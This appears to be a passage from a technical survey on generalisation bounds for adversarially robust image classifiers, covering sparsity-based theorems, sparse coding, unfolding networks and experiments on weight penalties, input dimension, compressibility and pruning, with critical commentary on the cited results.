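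The l-infinity version depends on the scale of the images. If the images have l2 norm at most 1, replacing ε with ε√d gives 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The proof then cannot guarantee that any neuron stays inactive, because a neuron's score, divided by its largest possible value, would have to be below −1.74 and is never below −1. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, one can divide the images by √d and multiply the first layer's weights by √d. The attack radius in the bound is then ε again, and the product of norms grows by a factor of √d. This growth has little effect on the bound because the product is divided by m. However, the first layer has d weights per neuron, so the term with P still grows like √d.

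### Sparsity and ordinary generalisation

In *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2023) use a PAC-Bayes argument instead of counting weights. Their theorem bounds ordinary risk, not adversarial risk, and applies to the trained network itself, without noise on its weights.

To apply the theorem, one fixes the number of neurons in each hidden layer that should stay inactive, and a relative size τ for changes to the weights. The bound has the form

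$$R(f)\le\frac1m\#\big\{i:\rho_0(f;x_i,y_i)<4Z\big((1+\tau)^L-1\big)\big\}+2(L-1)\,\zeta+\tilde O\bigg(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}m}\bigg).$$

Z is an upper limit on the scores, computed from the worst reduced weight matrices. ζ is the fraction of training images on which some hidden layer has too few neurons far enough from activation. KL is the usual PAC-Bayes divergence from an initial guess of the weights.

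Requiring more neurons to be inactive makes the reduced matrices smaller, which lowers Z and therefore the margin each training image needs. (The paper says at one point that Z grows with sparsity, but its definitions imply the opposite.) The stricter requirement also lets the network tolerate more noise, which lowers KL. But more images fail the sparsity condition, and each failure counts 2(L − 1) times.

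The choice of τ matters just as much. In a two-layer network with τ = 0.1, an image needs a margin of at least 0.84Z, and the largest possible margin is 2Z. Lowering τ to 0.01 reduces this requirement to 0.08Z and makes the sparsity condition ten times weaker, but it makes KL 100 times larger if the weights and sparsity levels stay the same.

Muthukumar and Sulam trained two-layer networks on MNIST with 100 to 1,000 hidden neurons, all with more weights than training images. With 100 neurons, the bound was non-vacuous when the initial guess was a network trained on 5% of the data. When the guess set all weights to zero, the bound was close to 1. Training penalised moving away from the guess, which directly reduces KL, so these results may not carry over to networks trained without this penalty.

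The same experiments help explain why the bound did not grow sharply with width. For each training image, Muthukumar and Sulam computed the fraction of weights that connect neurons or pixels not known to be stably inactive. For example, if 600 of 1,000 hidden neurons are stably inactive, this fraction is 0.4. Wider networks had smaller fractions, especially when τ was small.

The bound still depends on the input dimension. All d pixels feed the first layer, so the tolerated noise on each weight shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. If the distance from the initial guess stays fixed, the KL term grows like √d, up to logarithmic factors.

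It seems possible to extend the bound to l2 attacks, because the single-layer lemma already allows the input to change along with the weights. An l-infinity attack of radius ε can change the image by up to ε√d in l2 norm. For pixels between 0 and 1, the largest image norm also grows like √d, so the attack would enter such a bound as a relative change of ε. The inactive neurons would also have to stay inactive under this change, which is a strict requirement in high dimension because the weights of a typical random neuron are nearly perpendicular to the image.

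### Sparse coding

Sparse coding describes an image as a combination of a few patterns, called atoms, from a dictionary D. The code α of an image x minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-D\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_1 .$$

A larger λ leaves more atoms unused. An atom a_i of length 1 is unused whenever |⟨a_i, u⟩| < λ, where u = x − Dα is the part of the image that the code does not reproduce.

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) restate a result they published with Raman Arora in 2020. An unused atom stays unused under any l2 perturbation smaller than half its slack, λ − |⟨a_i, u⟩|. The code then changes by at most 1/√(1 − η) times the length of the perturbation, where η measures how far the dictionary is from preserving the lengths of sparse codes. With η = 0.36, this factor is 1.25. Taking half the slack as r and 1/√(1 − η) as ℓ, the certificate for ReLU layers also applies to a linear classifier that takes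 the code as input.

The factor of one half is unnecessary. The vector u is the point closest to x among all vectors whose inner product with every atom is at most λ in absolute value. Because these vectors form a convex set, perturbing x moves u no farther than it moves x. The inner product ⟨a_i, u⟩ therefore changes by at most the length of the perturbation, so the atom stays unused under any perturbation smaller than its full slack. With λ = 0.2 and an inner product of 0.12, the guaranteed radius rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

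For an l-infinity attack, the slack must exceed ε√d, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. The slack is at most λ, so λ must also exceed this value. If the images have l2 norm at most 1, a λ this large makes every code zero. Using pixel values between 0 and 1 instead allows a larger λ, but the code then reproduces less detail.

### Unfolding networks

An algorithm for finding sparse codes repeats the same few operations. An unfolding network turns each repetition into a layer and learns some of the parameters that the algorithm takes as given. In *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, Kouni (2025) proves generalisation bounds for one such network under attack.

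The network, ADMM-DAD, reconstructs an image of n pixels from d noisy measurements, with d smaller than n. This problem, called compressed sensing, arises in medical imaging. The design relies on the assumption that some matrix W turns typical images into sparse vectors. Every layer applies a linear map and then soft thresholding, which moves each number towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. All L layers share W, which is the only part of the network that is trained. W has N rows and n columns, and N can be much larger than n.

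Kouni uses the fast gradient method as the attack, changing the measurements by a step of l2 length ε to raise the squared reconstruction error. Kouni's bound, like Farnia and colleagues' bound for this method, applies only to this attack and assumes that the gradient never gets too small.

The proof covers the possible matrices W. A small change in W can change the reconstruction by an amount that grows exponentially with L and linearly with ε. But this amount enters the bound only through a logarithm, so with the other constants fixed, the gap is at most of order

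$$\sqrt{\frac{Nn\,\big(L+\ln(1+\varepsilon)\big)}{m}} .$$

Kouni states the growth rate with the product L ln(1 + ε) instead of this sum. The product cannot be right for small ε, because at ε = 0 it would rule out even an ordinary generalisation gap. The sum follows from the theorem and implies that the bound grows like √L with depth and hardly at all with attack strength.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Kouni converted the images to greyscale, which gives n = 1,024, and used N = 10,240 and d = 256. W then has about 10.5 million entries, and √(Nn/m) alone is about 14.5. A ten-layer network had the following mean squared errors per image.

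| ε | Test error under attack | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.000018 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.000041 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.000116 |

The gap grows by a factor of 6.4 from the weakest attack to the strongest. Kouni takes such growth to confirm the theory. The product would predict a factor of 8.3, but the sum predicts an increase of only about 3% if one ignores constants. An upper bound need not match the measured growth, but these results don't confirm the theorem. Increasing N also lowered the test errors with and without an attack, although the bound grows like √N.

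Kouni also compared ADMM-DAD with ISTA-net, an unfolding network whose learned matrix is orthogonal. On CIFAR-10, as ε rose from 0.01 to 1, ISTA-net's gap fell from 0.0070 to 0.0015, while its test error under attack rose from 0.023 to 0.229. ADMM-DAD did better on both measures throughout, but the two networks are derived from different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a larger matrix.

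Replacing ε with ε√d does not turn Kouni's bound into one for l-infinity attacks. That conversion works when a bound covers the worst perturbation in the l2 ball, but Kouni's theorem covers only one particular perturbation in it. The proof also does not extend to the usual one-step l-infinity attack, because that attack uses the signs of the gradient's entries, which can flip when W changes slightly.

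Comparing two networks at the same attacked measurements, as Xiao and colleagues do, should avoid both this difficulty and the gradient assumption. The bound would cover every l2 attack of radius ε and, after conversion, every l-infinity attack. The conversion factor √d would appear only inside the logarithm, and it would be 16 in these experiments because the attacker changes measurements instead of pixels. For ten layers and ε = 0.1, the bound would rise by about 4%.

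## What experiments show about dimension, sparsity and the gap

The theorems suggest that limiting the l1 norm of the weights narrows the robust generalisation gap, that extra input coordinates can widen it, and that sparse weights help. Researchers have tested each of these predictions, mostly with small networks and mostly on MNIST.

### Penalising the l1 norm

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the ten MNIST digits by minimising

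$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(Wx_i',y_i)+\lambda\|W\|_1 ,$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual smooth loss for classification, and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all weights. They used only 1,000 training images, because a small sample makes the gap easier to measure. For each pair of ε and λ they trained ten classifiers, each on a fresh random sample. The gap fell as λ increased.

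The same trend appeared in a ReLU network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. This time the experiment used the whole MNIST training set, and used PGD both to train the network and to measure its errors. The theorem about l1 limits covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer, so it does not apply to this network.

These results agree with the theory, but a smaller gap need not mean a lower adversarial risk. A strong enough penalty closes the gap by making the classifier useless. For a linear classifier with equally large classes and pixels between 0 and 1, moving the weights away from zero lowers the cross-entropy by at most 0.09 times their l1 norm, and the attack can only raise the loss. If λ is 0.09 or more, the best weights are therefore all zero. All classes then tie on every image, so there is no gap.

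The experiments also don't compare the l1 penalty with an l2 penalty. Any penalty that shrinks the weights lowers the Rademacher bound, so the results don't show that the l1 norm is the right one to limit.

### Resizing the images

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training without a penalty on three versions of MNIST, and found that the gap grew with d. The original images have d = 784. For d = 196, they replaced each 2-by-2 patch with a single pixel whose value was the square root of the sum of the four squared values. For d = 3,136, they replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. Both rules preserve the l2 norm of every image.

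Preserving the l2 norm matches the assumption behind the √d in their theory, but it also strengthens the attack. Enlarging the images to d = 3,136 halves every pixel value while ε stays the same, so the attack is twice as strong relative to the signal. A white stroke then has brightness 0.5, and an attacker with ε = 0.25 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On the original images this takes ε = 0.5.

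For a linear classifier, the enlargement has exactly the same effect as doubling ε. Suppose the four copies of a pixel have weights w₁ to w₄. They contribute (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)a/2 to the score, as a single original pixel would with weight

$$v=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4).$$

The attacker can change the contribution of the four copies by

$$\varepsilon\big(|w_1|+|w_2|+|w_3|+|w_4|\big)\ \ge\ 2\varepsilon|v| ,$$

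with equality if the four weights have the same sign. The best classifier for the enlarged images at radius ε therefore has the same adversarial margins as the best classifier for the original images at radius 2ε. If the copies start with equal weights, even the individual steps of gradient descent match.

The larger gap at d = 3,136 than at d = 784 shows that the gap of a linear classifier grows with ε over the range tested. But the gap nearly vanishes once ε is large enough for the attacker to turn all images into the same grey one, because the classifier then fails on all but one class in both training and test data.

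If the copies had kept the value a instead of a/2, the same calculation would give a radius of ε and the best adversarial margins would not change, which agrees with what Tanay and Griffin found when they enlarged MNIST images.

The comparison between 196 and 784 pixels is harder to interpret, because shrinking the images removes detail. It also reduces the number of weights from 7,840 to 1,960. With only 1,000 training images, having fewer weights may reduce overfitting even without an attack.

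### The opposite result in a convolutional network

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, repeated the comparison with the same three dimensions and again with 1,000 MNIST images, but found a larger gap at d = 196 than at d = 3,136. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect.

| | Yin and colleagues | Chu |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Linear | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers |
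| Attack during training | Worst perturbation, from a formula | One gradient step, with pixels clipped to between 0 and 1 |
| Attack norm | l-infinity | l1, l2 and l-infinity |
| Resizing | l2 norm preserved | Rule not given |
| Gap | Adversarial error | Training accuracy minus test accuracy |
| Larger gap | d = 3,136 | d = 196 |

The resizing rule alone could reverse the result. Suppose a thin white stroke covers two of the four pixels in a patch. Averaging the patch gives a brightness of 0.5, whereas the l2 rule of Yin and colleagues gives 1.41. At a fixed ε, averaging therefore makes the attack twice as strong relative to the stroke, and the l2 rule makes it about 30% weaker.

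Chu clips attacked pixels to between 0 and 1, which suggests that the images kept this range at every size. If the images instead followed the l2 rule, pixel values in the smallest ones could reach 2, and clipping would have darkened their brightest strokes. In either case, the strength of the attack varies with dimension.

The loss of detail could also widen the gap, even without an attack, because a large network can still fit 1,000 blurred digits but may recognise new ones less accurately. Chu reports the difference between training and test accuracy without specifying whether both are measured under attack, so it is hard to separate this effect from a loss of robustness.

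Chu explains the result with a theorem about how much an attack can change the Rademacher complexity of the losses. The change is at most the largest average increase in training loss that the attack can cause for any network in the class:

$$\big|\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_F)-\mathfrak R_S(\ell_F)\big|\ \le\ \sup_{f\in F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x_i'),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\Big).$$

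For a loss with slope at most 1, the right-hand side is at most ε times the largest Lipschitz constant in the class, whatever the width, depth or input dimension, but it does not shrink with more data. For two-class linear classifiers with l1 norm at most W, this general limit is εW. The exact analysis gives at most εW/(2√m), which is 63 times smaller at m = 1,000. Chu recovers the 1/√m rate for cases like this one, where the attack raises the loss by the same amount on every image.

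This theorem does not predict a larger gap for smaller images. In a separate bound, Chu replaces the usual 1/√m with a distance between the sample and the population of order m^(−1/d), and suggests that dimension affects the gap only through this distance. For m = 1,000, however, m^(−1/d) rises only from 0.965 at d = 196 to 0.998 at d = 3,136, so ignoring constants, the bound would be about 3% larger for the larger images.

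Neither experiment isolates the effect of input dimension. Yin and colleagues also change the strength of the attack relative to the image as they vary d, and Chu probably also changes the amount of detail. Enlarging images by copying pixels without changing their values would avoid both problems. For linear classifiers, the calculation above shows that the gap need not change with this enlargement.

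### Sparsity during adversarial training

Balda and colleagues tracked their sparsity bound over a single training run of their three-layer MNIST network. They trained it on unaltered images for the first half, then added PGD examples, slowly increasing the radius ε from 0.05 to 0.2. Throughout the run, they estimated the adversarial risk with ten steps of PGD at radius 0.2.

Ordinary training did not reduce the bound, but the bound and the estimated risk both started to fall once adversarial training began. Effective sparsity and effective joint sparsity also tended to fall in every layer, which means the weights became more concentrated. Balda and colleagues conclude that sparse weights improve both robustness and generalisation.

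The link between adversarial training and sparsity has a simple explanation for linear classifiers. Suppose training maximises the average adversarial margin over all two-class classifiers with l2 norm 1. Let u_k be the average of y·x_k over the training images, which measures how well pixel k alone separates the classes. The best weight is then proportional to

$$\mathrm{sgn}(u_k)\,\max(|u_k|-\varepsilon,\,0).$$

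The attack removes every pixel whose average signal is weaker than ε. For average signals u = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05), the best weights without an attack are proportional to u and have an effective sparsity of 3.4. Under an attack with ε = 0.2, the best weights are proportional to (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0) and have an effective sparsity of 1.9. A similar effect is likely in the first layer of a network, which receives the attack directly, but the argument does not extend easily to later layers.

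The experiment provides little evidence that sparsity narrows the gap. Adversarial training lowers the adversarial risk by design and also concentrates the weights, so lower risk would accompany more concentrated weights even if sparsity had no effect on generalisation. All the measurements also come from one network. Points along the same training run are not independent, so one run gives only one comparison between ordinary and adversarial training.

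Adversarial risk can also be high when the robust generalisation gap is small. An ordinarily trained MNIST network usually fails on most images at ε = 0.2, in both the training and test sets, so its gap is probably small. Adversarial training lowers the error on both sets, but usually more on the training set. The gap may therefore have widened in the second half of the run, while the complexity term meant to limit it fell.

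A better test is to change the weights directly and measure the effect. Balda Cañizares did this in his thesis by adding penalties that made the weight matrices both sparser and closer to low rank. The penalties significantly improved robustness, though less than adversarial training did. Low rank seemed to matter more in convolutional networks. This is stronger evidence that the structure of the weights affects robustness, but the effect of sparsity alone remains unclear because the most successful penalties promoted sparsity and low rank together. The results are also about robustness, not the difference between training and test error.

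### How compressibility can harm robustness

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They study networks in which a few neurons, or a few singular directions, account for most of each weight matrix's magnitude. Such networks are easy to compress because deleting the rest changes little. But an attacker who targets those neurons or directions can move the network's internal representation much further.

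Suppose a weight matrix has 400 singular values and a Frobenius norm of 1. If all the singular values are equal, each is 0.05, so the layer scales any change in its input by at most 0.05. If one singular value dominates, it is close to 1, and the layer scales a change in the corresponding direction by about 20 times as much, even though the Frobenius norm is the same.

Barsbey and colleagues describe this concentration with two numbers, both computed from the l1 norms of a layer's neurons. The remainder r is the share of the sum of the norms that lies outside the k largest, and the spread β is defined so that the k-th largest norm equals 1 − β times the largest. For k = 2, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both have a remainder of 1/7, but their spreads are 0.8 and 0. The strongest neuron in the first list is much larger, so an attacker has more to exploit.

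For a layer with h inputs and h neurons, suppose each neuron has at most k₁ non-zero weights. Their theorem then implies

$$\|W\|_{1,\infty}\ \le\ \frac{1-r}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h\,k_1}}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

The full theorem also allows small weights outside the k₁ largest, which adds a term. The bound rises when fewer neurons dominate or when their norms are more unequal. A similar inequality limits the spectral norm when a few singular values dominate, with √h in place of √(hk₁).

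The inequality holds because the k largest norms add up to (1 − r) times the total, so the k-th largest is at most (1 − r)/k times the total. Dividing by 1 − β bounds the largest norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is at most √(hk₁)‖W‖_F.

For a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues obtain an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the layers' limits and correcting for alignment between neighbouring layers. The correction accounts for the fact that amplifying a direction does no harm if the next layer ignores it. Each correction factor compares the combined effect of neighbouring layers with the product of their separate norms, and is at most 1. Multiplying the limit on the Lipschitz constant by ε and a norm of the final layer's weights limits how far the adversarial risk can exceed the ordinary risk.

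These are upper bounds, so an increase in the bound does not prove that a network becomes more vulnerable. They can also be loose. With h = 100, a Frobenius norm of 10 and all the weight spread evenly over four neurons, the layer inequality gives a bound of 250, while the true (1,∞)-norm is 50. Simply applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each neuron gives 100. Much of the case therefore depends on the experiments.

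### Experiments on compressible networks

In their simplest experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons and penalised the sum of the first layer's singular values. They rescaled that layer after every step to keep its Frobenius norm constant, so the penalty could concentrate the weights but not shrink them. As the penalty grew, the network tolerated more pruning, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply.

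They also tested the mechanism directly. In the more compressible networks, the attacks aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions, and input perturbations of the same size caused a larger relative change in the hidden layer. This evidence is more informative than a correlation between compressibility and accuracy because it comes from testing the proposed link between them.

Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly when trained with a penalty that favoured a few dominant neurons. Robust accuracy fell even as a fraction of ordinary accuracy, so worse classification overall doesn't fully explain the drop. The effect also appeared in ResNet-18 and, on other datasets, in VGG16 and a wide residual network. The l-infinity radius for ordinarily trained networks was 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

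The ResNet-18 experiments used a penalty that is unaffected by the overall scale of the weights. The more common group lasso penalises the sum of the neurons' l2 norms, so it also makes the weights smaller. Barsbey and colleagues found that smaller weights reduce the network's sensitivity, but concentration increases it and eventually outweighs the reduction. The l1 penalty of Yin and colleagues also shrinks weights as it makes them sparser, so part of its benefit may come from the smaller scale.

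Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary and a highly compressible ResNet-18 for ten epochs, with various proportions of adversarial examples. Raising the proportion increased robust accuracy and reduced ordinary accuracy in both networks, but the compressible one kept its disadvantage. Adversarial training from the start, at the usual radius of 8/255, gave almost the same pattern.

The weakness also carried over to a new task. After training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the penalty, they replaced only its final linear classifier with one for the CIFAR-10 classes. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the adapted network was on CIFAR-10.

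Another experiment varied the size and concentration of the weights separately. Increasing the Frobenius norm of each layer made networks more vulnerable to attacks designed for individual images. Concentrating the weights at a fixed Frobenius norm had the same effect, but it also made the networks vulnerable to a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the network on many images. This fits the proposed mechanism, since an attacker can target the same few dominant directions on every image.

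### Which kind of sparsity helps

The results of Barsbey and colleagues do not contradict the sparsity theorem, because the researchers measured the difference between adversarial and ordinary risk, whereas the theorem limits how far the adversarial risk of a compressed network can exceed an error on the training set. A sparse network can have a small robust generalisation gap and still be vulnerable if attacks also succeed on many training images. However, the experiments challenge the broader claim by Balda and colleagues that sparse weights make networks more robust.

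Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of sparsity, and from holding different norms fixed. The table compares four ways of arranging weights of equal size in a layer with 100 inputs, 100 neurons and a fixed Frobenius norm of 10. Here s̄₁ is the effective sparsity of each neuron in use and s̄₂ is the effective joint sparsity of the layer.

| Inputs per neuron (s̄₁) | Neurons in use (s̄₂) | (1,∞)-norm | √(s̄₁s̄₂) | Product of the last two |
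|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 4 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 40 |

Using fewer inputs per neuron lowers the (1,∞)-norm and so limits what an l-infinity attacker can do. Accordingly, the bound in Barsbey and colleagues' inequality falls with k₁. But using fewer neurons raises the norm from 10 to 50, since each of the four remaining neurons needs larger weights to keep the Frobenius norm the same.

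Each change reduces √(s̄₁s̄₂) in the sparsity theorem from 100 to 20, but their effects on the bound can differ because the theorem first rescales every layer to have a (1,∞)-norm of 1. This divides the margins by the original norm. If the margins before rescaling stay the same and are small afterwards, the layer's contribution to the complexity term is roughly proportional to the product in the last column, which is 1,000 with either 100 neurons or four. The smaller margins also increase the other layers' contributions, so concentrating the weights on fewer neurons does not improve the bound.

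When the Frobenius norm and the original margins are fixed, the two theories therefore agree that sparsity within each neuron helps but concentrating the weight on a few neurons does not. If the (1,∞)-norm is fixed instead, removing neurons reduces the total weight without making the layer more sensitive, and the sparsity theorem gives a better guarantee. Real training fixes neither norm exactly, so the effect of a sparsity penalty depends on how it changes the scale of the weights.

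### Pruning under attack

Pruning deletes weights or neurons during or after training, usually to save memory and computing time. Barsbey and colleagues took two ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, one with the compressibility penalty and one without it, and pruned them by removing a growing share of the filters in each layer.

The compressible network had lower ordinary and robust accuracy at every level of pruning than the network trained without the penalty had before pruning. However, the network trained without the penalty lost both kinds of accuracy as it was pruned, while the compressible one kept considerably more. Compressibility therefore hurts a network that stays at full size but helps one that has to be small.

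Two changes based on the theory, used together, greatly improved how well a mildly compressible network kept its accuracy after pruning. The first pruned each layer until its remainder r reached a common value, instead of removing the same share of filters from every layer. The second added a training penalty on differences between the norms of the largest 5% of filters in each layer, which lowers the spread β.

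Other studies of pruning and compression have also had mixed results. As Barsbey and colleagues recount, Savostianova and co-authors found in 2023 that low-rank layers can make a network more sensitive near individual images. Feng and co-authors reported in 2025 that moderate sparsity can improve robustness but too much makes networks fragile again. Barsbey and colleagues also report that in recent benchmarks, including one by Piras and co-authors from 2024, pruning methods designed for robustness were at best marginally better than simply removing small weights.

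### Do the bounds predict the gap?

A bound can be useful if it limits the error rate to a number below 1, or if it ranks networks correctly even when its values are too large. The MNIST experiments support the first use less than the second. For the linear classifiers of Yin and colleagues, with 1,000 images, ten classes and an l1 limit of W on each class's weights, the usual estimate of the ordinary complexity part of their published bound is about 7.7W/γ. No margin can exceed 2W when pixels lie between 0 and 1, so this part is at least 3.8 for any useful γ.

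The attack adds 2εW/γ to that bound, or 0.1 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 2W. Both parts double with the larger constant from their proof. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain the error rate in these experiments. The experiments instead tested the direction in which the gap changes with the l1 norm, and this matched the theory.

The bound of Balda and colleagues has a similar limitation. They plotted it without constants and logarithms, and for their network at γ = 1 and ε = 0.2 the formula gives about 2.8 even if every effective sparsity is only 10. A fall in such a value during training can only support a claim about ranking, and one training run is not enough to test that claim.

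Chu tests more directly how the gap depends on network size. In convolutional networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, increasing the width or changing the depth from two to four to six layers did not make the gap grow sharply. Several bounds for deep networks contain a factor √(P/m), where P is the number of weights and m is the number of training images. The last layer of these networks alone has 10,240 weights, so the factor is at least 3.2.

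An upper bound that grows with width can still be valid when the gap is flat, but it would wrongly rank wide networks as worse. This conclusion takes into account only the factor for the number of weights. The norms of the weights and the margins can also change with width, and one would have to compute the whole bound for each trained network to see whether these changes offset the growth in that factor.

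The few published values give mixed evidence. The PAC-Bayes bound that Xiao and colleagues computed for VGG-19 ranks MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the right order, but its values exceed 10,000 even for MNIST. The ranking is also an easy test, because the three datasets obviously increase in difficulty. Barsbey and colleagues report that their Lipschitz bound correlates with the difference between adversarial and ordinary risk. This supports using the bound to measure sensitivity, but not to predict the robust generalisation gap.

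A harder test would be to train many networks on the same dataset to the same adversarial training error, with different widths, penalties and random seeds, and check whether the networks with smaller bounds also have lower adversarial test errors.
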